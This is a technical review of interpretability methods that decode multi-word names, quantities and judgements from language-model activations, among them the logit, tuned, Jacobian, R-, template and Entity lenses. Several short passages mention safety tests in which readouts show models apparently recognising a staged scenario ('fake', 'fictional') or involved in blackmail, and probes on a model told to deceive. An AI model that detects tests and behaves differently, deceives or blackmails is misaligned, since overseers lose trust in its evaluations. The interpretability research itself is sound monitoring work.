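# Decoding Intermediate Representations That Are Not a Single Token in Language Models

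## Why a one-word readout is not enough

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes many intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Most of these results never appear in its output, and interpretability research tries to turn them into something a person can read. The simplest tools return one word, or a fragment of a word, at a time. This is often useful, but it fails when the model has computed a long name, a quantity, a probability or a judgement. Researchers have developed several families of newer methods to address this failure.

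### How a prompt passes through a model

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) includes a prompt that begins "The boundary around an object that has gravity strong enough to trap light" and ends with "is the". The correct continuation is "event horizon". The natural way to reach it is to first identify the object as a black hole, but "black hole" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An unstated value like this is an intermediate, and a question that needs one is a multi-hop prompt. A model could also have memorised a direct link from the description to "event horizon", so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model uses "black hole" as an intermediate.

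Before the model computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies run from about 50,000 entries to more than 250,000. Common words are usually one token, while rarer words and most names take several. Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model maintains a vector of numbers, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, with some normalisation left out, as

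$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Attention, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$, brings in information from other positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms what is already at the position. The value of the residual stream at one layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state. The activation holds little beyond the identity of the current token at the first layer, but holds a prediction of the next token by the last layer.

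The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns that last vector into a prediction. It has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the final activation by it gives every token a score. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities. If the model predicts correctly in the example, the highest score at the final "the" belongs to the first token of "event horizon".

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

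Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding early. That is the whole of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the model's own arithmetic. If $F_k$ is whatever layer $k$ adds, the final scores are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big] W_U ,$$

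where LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The logit lens sets the sum, the contribution of all later layers, to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U .$$

The output is a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position. These lists converge fairly steadily towards the model's final answer on GPT-2, but the method works badly on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing sensible appeared before layer 21. The formula assumes that middle layers encode information in the same coordinates as the last layer, but they often use different ones.

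The tuned lens corrects the coordinates. For each layer it adds a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and a trained constant vector $b_\ell$ in front of the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) .$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the resulting token distribution as close as possible to the model's final-layer distribution. The trained readout predicts the model's output clearly better than the logit lens does at every depth.

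That same training target makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding intermediates. On the black-hole prompt, the training objective rewards a high score for the start of "event horizon" at every layer and penalises a high score for "black". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question where the model had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the model's depth onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens did rank "Mars" first, but only in the upper layers; below about 58 percent of the depth, it gave fragments such as "vah". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediates, the tuned lens recovered fewer intermediates than the logit lens. In roughly the first third of the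 model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the lens's advantage in predicting the output came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

### What a single token leaves out

Both lenses end in the unembedding, so they can only rank entries in the vocabulary. This limit matters little when a single token can name each step of a computation. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", token-level readouts from Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers.

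A token-level readout cannot return "black hole" as one entry, because the phrase is not a single token. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest result Gong and colleagues got was "black", at rank 8, using the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that scores tokens by an activation's average effect on later output. "Black" is equally consistent with black coffee, but a reader who already knows the answer will fill in the rest without noticing, which makes the method look better than it is. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" does not solve the problem, because the sum is the same for "hole black". The result for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, is slightly better. Gurnee and colleagues found both words in the readout, but as separate entries that the reader has to join.

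Even when a number has its own token, a token readout can leave the quantity unclear. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to count silently the characters in each line of a passage, the readout after a forty-character line contained "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". This list doesn't show whether the activation holds an exact count or a rough magnitude. The model's format for numbers may also not match the number tokens. The same researchers tried to swap four kinds of concept inside the model: countries, months, animals and number words. Number words had the weakest match between the activation and the token's direction, and swapping them rarely worked. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small integers elsewhere or in a form that the tokens miss. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) cites earlier findings that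 models represent days of the week on a circle and calendar years on a helix, shapes that a ranked list of tokens does not show.

An activation can also hold a whole probability distribution. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a test on small models trained on sequences from a hidden Markov process, which moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer would keep a running probability for each hidden state. Linear regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space where the projected activations closely matched the observer's probabilities.

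Jerpelea moved the test to more ordinary text. A teacher model wrote documents while Jerpelea's code nudged its activations along one of eight directions, chosen to be hard to interpret. A hidden variable that stepped around a ring of eight states determined which direction was active. A 110-million-parameter student then trained on the text alone. A linear map from the student's activations to the correct probabilities over the eight states reached an $R^2$ of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than guessing the average. The map picked the true state 58 percent of the time, against 76 percent for an ideal observer who knew the generating process. A second student, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state at random, still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the recovered signal is therefore accumulated evidence about the current state,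 and only a small part reflects knowledge of the ring. The recovered content is still a set of eight probabilities over unnamed states, which no vocabulary entry could express.

Relations between concepts disappear as well. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not say what has how many of what.

A one-word readout is least adequate for judgements and intentions, because they are usually claims about something. Gong and colleagues gave a model two versions of a puzzle about ages, one consistent and one self-contradictory, and it answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. A lens that could rank phrases returned "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other. The model had seen the prompt when it proposed the candidate phrases, so their exact wording is less reliable than the difference between the two cases. Single tokens do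 carry some of this information. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues saw "fake" and "fictional" in readouts from models that appeared to recognise a staged scenario, but the reader must infer what is fake. In a scenario involving blackmail, the top entries included "black" and "ext".

### Content that lies across several positions

All of these examples concern what one activation contains. A separate difficulty is that the model has a residual stream at every position and can leave different parts of a computation at different positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. They could read the first number at the early dots, the second further along, and the total just before the answer. The logit lens can read each of these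 numbers because each has a one-token name, but someone still has to find the right positions and combine the results. With "black hole", the position is known but the vocabulary has no single token for the name.

### The families of methods

Extended vocabulary lenses resemble the logit lens most closely. They keep its ranked list but add whole words and phrases, each with its own direction in activation space.

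A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that a researcher trains on activations $h$ with known labels. The function $g$ only converts the result to the right form, such as a probability. A probe can return a number or a distribution, but only for a property that the researcher chose in advance. Jerpelea's map to eight probabilities is a linear probe.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another and measures how the output changes. This tests whether the activations matter to the output, but does not by itself describe what they represent.

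Self-description elicitation inserts an activation into a language model, often a copy of the one under study, and prompts the model to describe what the activation encodes. This requires no additional training, but the model was never trained to interpret a vector inserted in the middle of its input.

Verbalizers are language models that researchers train for exactly that task, for instance on activations paired with questions and answers about them.

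### Decodable, used, accurately described

If one of these methods returns "black hole" for the activation at the final "the", someone might conclude that the information is decodable, meaning that a procedure can extract it from the activation. They might also draw the stronger conclusion that the model uses it to arrive at "event horizon". If the method returns a sentence, they might conclude that the sentence accurately describes what the activation holds. Evidence can support any one of these conclusions while the others are false.

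*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) precisely distinguishes variables that a linear probe can decode from variables that the model uses. A variable is linearly decodable if a probe predicts it with low error. A probe is intervention-faithful to the extent that shifting the represented value by $\delta$ changes the model's output as a true change of $\delta$ would. A direction can help the probe even if changing it has no effect on the model's output. Lenses have a similar limitation. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

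In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how large the gap can be between what a probe detects and what the model uses. They took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that decomposes activations into many rarely active parts. They deleted groups of these features while the model judged statements under instructions to deceive. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other, the difference shrank, with the shared features flipping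 12 percent of answers and the features that mattered mainly to the probe flipping 8.5 percent.

A model can use the same information for one task but not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the readout whatever they asked. When they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. When it continued text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it had some measure of their length, yet no number appeared in the readout. If information is missing from the readout, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

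Accuracy becomes a more pressing concern when a method can write free text, because the language model writing it can produce a confabulation, a plausible statement that the activation does not support. A description can also be correct for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may reconstruct the original input from the activation and infer its answer from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion. This would be hard to notice on the black-hole prompt, because a verbalizer that recovered only the words about gravity and trapped light could solve the riddle itself and report "black hole" whether or not the model under study had solved it. Nor does an incorrect description show that the information is missing from the activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a linear probe could recover where researchers had disturbed a model's activations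 even on trials where the model reported the wrong location.

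## Recovering names of several tokens from one hidden state

If the black-hole prompt had named its object, "black" and "hole" would have been consecutive tokens. These models only attend backwards, so the activation at "black" cannot depend on "hole", and the earliest activation that could represent the whole phrase is the one at its last token. When the model is instead about to write a name, as at the final "the" of that prompt, the activation has to favour "event" but doesn't have to contain "horizon" yet.

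Researchers have recovered names that span several tokens from single activations in both situations. However, the decoder is often a language model trained on text containing the same names, so it can complete a name that the activation only partly encodes. For example, a decoder that finds only "event" in the activation can add "horizon" because it learned the full phrase in training.

### Names the model is about to write

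In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much upcoming text they could predict from one activation. The 28-layer model GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They tried to predict "York" and "City", as well as "New", from the activation at "in". They tested four decoders on 1,000 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

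Two of the decoders are linear maps. One turns the activation directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the other predicts the final-layer activation at a later position and then applies the unembedding. The remaining two decoders copy the activation into a second run of GPT-J, at the same layer and at the last position of an unrelated prompt. If the second run then produces "New York City", the activation carried information about that continuation. The fixed-prompt version uses ordinary words, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", while the learned-prompt version uses ten vectors trained separately for each layer to make the second run's predictions match the original ones.

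The table gives the share of positions where each decoder's top token matched GPT-J's, at the decoder's best layer.

| Decoder | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to final-layer activation | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

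For the second token, a baseline built from counts of two-token sequences reached 20.1 percent, less than half the learned prompt's score. The learned prompt did best on activations from the middle layers. The method may partly explain this, because the second run has few layers left to process an activation transplanted near the top. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found the most information about future tokens in the last layer of a smaller, eight-layer model.

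How much of the 48.4 percent came from the activation is hard to tell. For a token $N$ places beyond the next one, the transplant methods compute

$$\hat{y}_{M+N} = G\big([c_1,\dots,c_M,\,x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}]\ \|\ h^\ell_M := h^\ell_T\big),$$

where $G$ is GPT-J, the $c$'s are the prompt, and the part after the double bar is the transplant. The $x$'s are the tokens of the original continuation. When the decoder has to predict "York", it has therefore already received "New". This probably explains why the fixed prompt improves with distance, as each further step gives it more of the real text. Counts of two-token sequences are a weak substitute for GPT-J's own ability to continue "New". A stricter control would transplant an activation from an unrelated text and keep everything else the same.

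The linear maps never receive "New", and their accuracy falls with distance. Even these maps can do some completion, because a map trained on 100,000 examples can learn that activations predicting "New" often come before "York".

The learned prompt was no better on names than on other text. For named entities of several tokens, it scored 44, 42 and 37 percent on the second, third and fourth tokens. Its accuracy depended much more on how confident the model was in its next token. Second-token accuracy rose from 26 percent in the least confident group to 95 percent in the most confident. *Future Lens* is therefore better described as reading out predictable continuations than names. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", it returned "Back to the Future" at "from" in a late layer, but at "Marty" several layers gave the surname "McDonough". Later studies reviewed in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*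 (2026) suggest that how much future text can be decoded depends on the task and on how far ahead the text is.

### Names the model has just read

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict, from the activation at one position, the token there, the next token, or one of the three before it. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply within the first layers. This is close to the opposite of what one might expect if the activation there represents the whole name. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, but it also appeared at the ends of ordinary words that take several tokens.

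They interpret this erasure as a by-product of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole, and they turned it into a score for finding such units in text. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$,

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

$\delta(t,i)$ is the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe at position $t$ assigns to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies outside. A high score means that the activations lost information about tokens within the sequence but not about those before it. For example, "Calgary" consists of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". The fragment "g" plus "ary" gets a lower score because the activation at "g" also loses information about "Cal", which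 lies outside the fragment.

The researchers divided 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. Llama-2-7b yielded about 1,800 sequences, including "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean", and 44.9 percent of them were multi-token words or named entities. Llama-3-8b yielded about 900, of which only 5 percent were multi-token words or named entities. Many of the other sequences were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". The method found less than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the articles, so it does not produce a complete inventory of a model's vocabulary.

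The score doesn't use a decoder to write out the name, so no decoder can fill in missing parts. But the score doesn't recover the name from the activation either. It shows only that the name's tokens became harder to read, and the presence of the whole name is inferred from that. "Erasure" is also a strong word for a failed linear probe, because the information may remain at another position or in a nonlinear form, as *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) notes. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs give a transformer different activations, so the exact text is recoverable in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that result for the activations at all positions together, so the activation at the last position could still lose the spelling of a name.

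### How the pieces become a word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the whole word directly in the activation. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, the nearest vector was the original word's more than 80 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the activation itself held the word, because the test only compares vectors and doesn't use a language model to generate an answer.

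The comparison is impossible for words without a token of their own. For these words, the researchers gave Llama the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the activation. This method is Patchscopes, a form of self-description elicitation. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64 percent of the time. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed with activations from every layer.

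Success rose steeply around layers 3 and 4. If Llama had been guessing each word from its last token, the earliest activations should have worked about as well, since they contain little besides that token. The layers in between must therefore have added information about the rest of the word. They may not have added all of it, because Llama could still have guessed what was missing.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested words with a common ending, such as "eating" split into "eat" and "ing". They deleted the MLP updates that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5 percent of layers, and recovery fell from 85 to 18 percent. When they did the same to split country names, Llama named the right capital 41 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent after random deletions. The model therefore uses the assembled word to recall facts.

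In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the assembly more closely with activation patching. Llama-2-7B represents "po" plus "or" almost as it represents "poor", but it doesn't represent "err" plus "or" nearly as well. Across thousands of such pairs with the same last token, they copied the output of one early attention layer from the successful run into the failed one. This moved the failed run's representation 53 percent of the way to that of the successful word. In pairs with the same first token, copying the attention output had almost no effect, while copying the MLP output from that layer again closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention thus brings in the identity of the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. They found attention and the MLP in these same roles in twelve models.

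The two studies disagree on what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled up its output and saw the word's representation improve smoothly, with no threshold, which they take as evidence against a lookup. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, also found intermediate stages. Their tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the activation at "ay" in the first layer, but could not repeat "Layla" from the activation at "la" until the fifth. Busigin and Pinter tested only words that also exist as single tokens, so it is still unknown whether names that have no single token form in the same way.

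Separate evidence suggests that models copy names as units. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer, that attend to the end of a name when the model is about to repeat it. "Waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". To score a head, the researchers copied its output from a prompt that had contained the word into one that had not, and measured how much more probable "ax" became. Both prompts already ended in "w", so the score excludes what "w" alone predicts. With random tokens in place of names, the largest effects were at least three times smaller. This method controls for completion better than the *Future Lens* baseline does, but not entirely, because a head that transmitted only "some kind of bird" might also make "ax" more probable after "w".

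### The Entity Lens

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, built a readout specifically for names, the Entity Lens. They take the activation $z_\ell$ at the last token of a name and feed it back into the same model as though it were an input token. A second vector, the task vector $\theta_\ell$, does the work of a written instruction to produce the name. The model then writes the name $m_1,\dots,m_k$ one token at a time. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only $\theta_\ell$, to maximise

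$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(m_j \mid z_\ell,\ \theta_\ell,\ m_1,\dots,m_{j-1})$$

over the names in the training set. Each layer has one task vector, which serves for every name. The names come from CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news text with names marked, and an answer counts only if it matches the original exactly. In a second version, the model also receives the text in which the name occurred.

The best models recovered up to 65 percent of names from the activation alone. These are the results for Microsoft's Phi-2:

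| What the model received | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Input vector of the name's last token | 33% |
| Average of the input vectors of all its tokens | 51% |
| Activation at the last token, layer 20 | 64% |
| The same activation plus the original text | 93% |
| Activation after a random three-token sequence | 9% |
| The same kind of activation plus the original text | 19% |

Morand and colleagues take the gap between names and random sequences as strong evidence that models represent entities in a special way. The gap shows that the lens cannot recover arbitrary preceding tokens. But a decoder that used its own knowledge to complete familiar names from their last token would produce the same gap, because no decoder can complete a random sequence that way.

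The 33 percent in the first row is more informative. A token's input vector is the same in every text, so it contains nothing about the tokens before it. About 13 percent of the test names are single tokens, at least with the tokenizer of the Pythia models in the same study, and need no completing. Roughly 20 percentage points must then come from Phi-2 inferring the rest of a name from its last token. The rise from 33 to 64 percent is a fairer estimate of what the layers added to the activation, though some of the 64 percent may still come from Phi-2 completing names that are only partly recorded there.

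The errors suggest that such partial records are common. "Roberto Mancini" was decoded as "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian football manager, and "Kim Pan Keun" as "Lee Dong-kook", another Korean name. In both cases the activation seems to have encoded the kind of person but not the name. "Major" became "John Major", which looks like completion of a partial name, although the surrounding text may have identified him. "Rangoon" became "Yangon", which is correct but which the metric counts as wrong.

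Averaging the activations over all tokens of a name improved recovery, which also suggests that the last token's activation does not encode the full name. But an average does not preserve token order, and "ITALY" was decoded as "YALIT". Valois, Souza and colleagues (2025) preserve the order in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* by representing a word as a sequence of vectors.

A name's frequency in the Pile, a large training corpus, predicted successful recovery better than its number of tokens did. This fits both explanations, since a frequent name is easier to store and easier to complete. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last activation usually does not contain the whole name when the name is rare. They could train an artificial vector that made the model write almost any name, so the decoder is not the limiting factor.

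Their abstract says that models can represent and manipulate even entities unseen during training. The evidence comes from the version that includes the original text, where the model can find the name and copy it, so it does not show that one activation held a name absent from the training data. Copying also depends on more than the name's own tokens. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that when the surrounding tokens could not attend to a name, models had trouble reproducing it exactly, even though the position generating the answer could still attend to it.

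An activation can also be informative about an entity without yielding its exact name. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 landmarks to turn the activation for a landmark into one for its country, and the lens then produced the correct country 74 percent of the time. Averaging the activations, which had helped with names, lowered this accuracy.

All of these accuracy figures concern names that are already in the text or about to appear in it. "Black hole" in the original prompt is neither, and the closest case in this work is a demonstration. Given "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the Entity Lens returned "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" from Phi-2's activations. It writes one name per activation, whereas the phrase lens of Gong and colleagues ranks many candidates. With a single task vector for all layers, "Eiffel Tower" appeared only at the last layer listed, where it could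 be the model's prediction of the next words. Phi-2 also does the decoding, and it could have produced "Eiffel Tower" from an activation that held only "Paris" and "landmark".

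## Lenses that score whole words and phrases

The Entity Lens relies on a language model to write out each name, and that model can add information missing from the activation. A vocabulary lens is less prone to this because it gives every entry a direction in activation space and scores the entry by how strongly the activation points in that direction. Finding a direction for a phrase such as "black hole" is harder. Attempts start from the Jacobian lens, which has directions only for single tokens.

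### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough,

$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

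The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. On a single prompt it mixes the words an activation generally pushes the model towards with whatever the model is doing with them in that prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* isolates the general tendency by averaging over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

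The lens puts this one matrix in place of all the later layers, then applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The top entries are the tokens that such an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

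The normalisation multiplies by a fixed diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ and divides by a number that is the same for every token. The ranking therefore depends only on

$$\langle d_\ell(w), h_\ell\rangle, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w ,$$

where $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$. There is one row per token, so the lens has one direction per token and none for anything longer.

Researchers can also use these directions to edit an activation. To exchange concept $s$ for concept $t$, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$, read off the activation's coordinates $c = V^{+}h$ with the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$, and swap them:

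$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The rest of the activation stays as it was. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby".

Swaps do not always work this well. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) edited one activation at a time in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model. Each prompt contained five solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new item. Swapping one country for another produced the new country's capital 73 percent of the time at the best layer. Swapping products produced the new product's maker 45 percent of the time. The swap almost never worked on antonyms and English–French translation, even though pasting in the new word's whole activation succeeded at least 80 percent of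 the time. At layer 4, the lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions, so its directions poorly matched the model's representation of them. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the averaged matrix approximates. Let $y$ be the average final-layer activation from position $t$ onwards. The best linear prediction of $y$ from $h$ uses the regression matrix $W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. If $y$ is a smooth function $f$ of $h$, and $h$ has a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

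$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = W^* .$$

If activations were Gaussian, averaging derivatives would amount to fitting a regression. Real activations are not Gaussian, and a linear map cannot reproduce the curvature of the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources shrank towards the final layer, which helps explain why the lens returns mostly noise in the first third of a model. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average, and many of these pairs link a position to its own next-token prediction. Using only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest derivatives improved the recovery of intermediates.

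The lemma ignores that in a real model, $y$ also depends on activations at other positions. A regression on $h$ includes the effects of whatever is correlated with $h$, while a derivative holds the other activations at that layer fixed. This difference may be why the Jacobian lens recovers intermediates that the tuned lens skips.

### R-lens

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens*, suspected that errors accumulate as derivatives pass back through many layers. They changed how the derivatives are calculated but kept the model's forward computation the same. They treat the divisor in each normalisation and the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function as constants, and split the signal evenly between the two branches that the MLP multiplies together. The resulting lens still has one direction per token.

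The change makes some concepts readable at much earlier layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens returned "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens did so only from layer 14. Deletion tests suggest that the directions matter to the answer, rather than only reflecting a stored association between words. On 30 multi-hop questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the intermediate answer lowered accuracy more on nearly every model than deleting the Jacobian lens direction did.

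The study found no gain over the Jacobian lens on its smallest models, and the Jacobian lens itself may offer little on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. However, GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens.

### Why token directions do not add up to a phrase

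The obvious way to score "black hole" is to add the directions of its tokens. The score of the sum is

$$\langle d(\text{black}) + d(\text{hole}),\, h\rangle = \langle d(\text{black}), h\rangle + \langle d(\text{hole}), h\rangle .$$

Adding the lens's scores for "black" and "hole" gives "black hole" the same sum as "hole black", and the sum adds no information to the two scores. A very high score for "black" gives the phrase a high sum even if "hole" scores low. Gurnee and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

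Differentiating the probability of the whole phrase is also complicated. That probability is $P(\text{black})\,P(\text{hole} \mid \text{black})$, and the second factor requires running the model with "black" already in the text. Computing it for every phrase in every context would mean feeding in the phrase's opening tokens each time.

### The template lens

The template lens gets its directions from examples. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, on varied topics and in varied styles, that end just before the word would naturally appear. The passages never contain the word itself. They ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position, which gives a mean $\mu_w(\ell)$ for each word $w$ and layer $\ell$. The template is

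$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big),$$

where $\mu(\ell)$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting $\mu(\ell)$ is the centring step and removes what all the passages share. Multiplying by the inverse covariance is the whitening step, which reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever word comes next.

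An example with invented numbers shows why whitening matters. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with overall mean $(20, 3)$ and variances 100 and 1. Before "black hole" the mean is $(30, 5)$, a shift of $(10, 2)$. Whitening divides each coordinate of the shift by its variance, so with $\lambda$ near zero the template is $(0.1, 2)$.

An activation of $(40, 2)$ from an unrelated passage differs from the overall mean by $(20, -1)$, and one of $(20, 5)$ from a passage about black holes differs by $(0, 2)$. Scored against the unwhitened shift, the unrelated activation gets $10 \times 20 - 2 \times 1 = 198$ and the relevant one only 4. Scored against the template, the unrelated activation gets $0.1 \times 20 - 2 \times 1 = 0$ and the relevant one still gets 4. The template gives the first coordinate little weight because large values there are common before any word.

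Stein's lemma links the template to the Jacobian lens. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that $w$ comes next, given activation $x$. For Gaussian activations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)] .$$

The left side is close to what the Jacobian lens measures for a single token. The right side is the template up to scale, because weighting activations by the chance that $w$ follows gives the shift $\mu_w - \mu$ times the overall probability of $w$. The derivation allows $w$ to be more than one token, but it assumes that activations are Gaussian and that the next word depends on $x$ alone.

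In the blackmail scenario, the template lens returned "blackmail" instead of the fragments "black" and "ext". Templates also improved swaps. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the man who wrote *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After they swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one, it answered "German". The reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the directions of the first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not work in either case.

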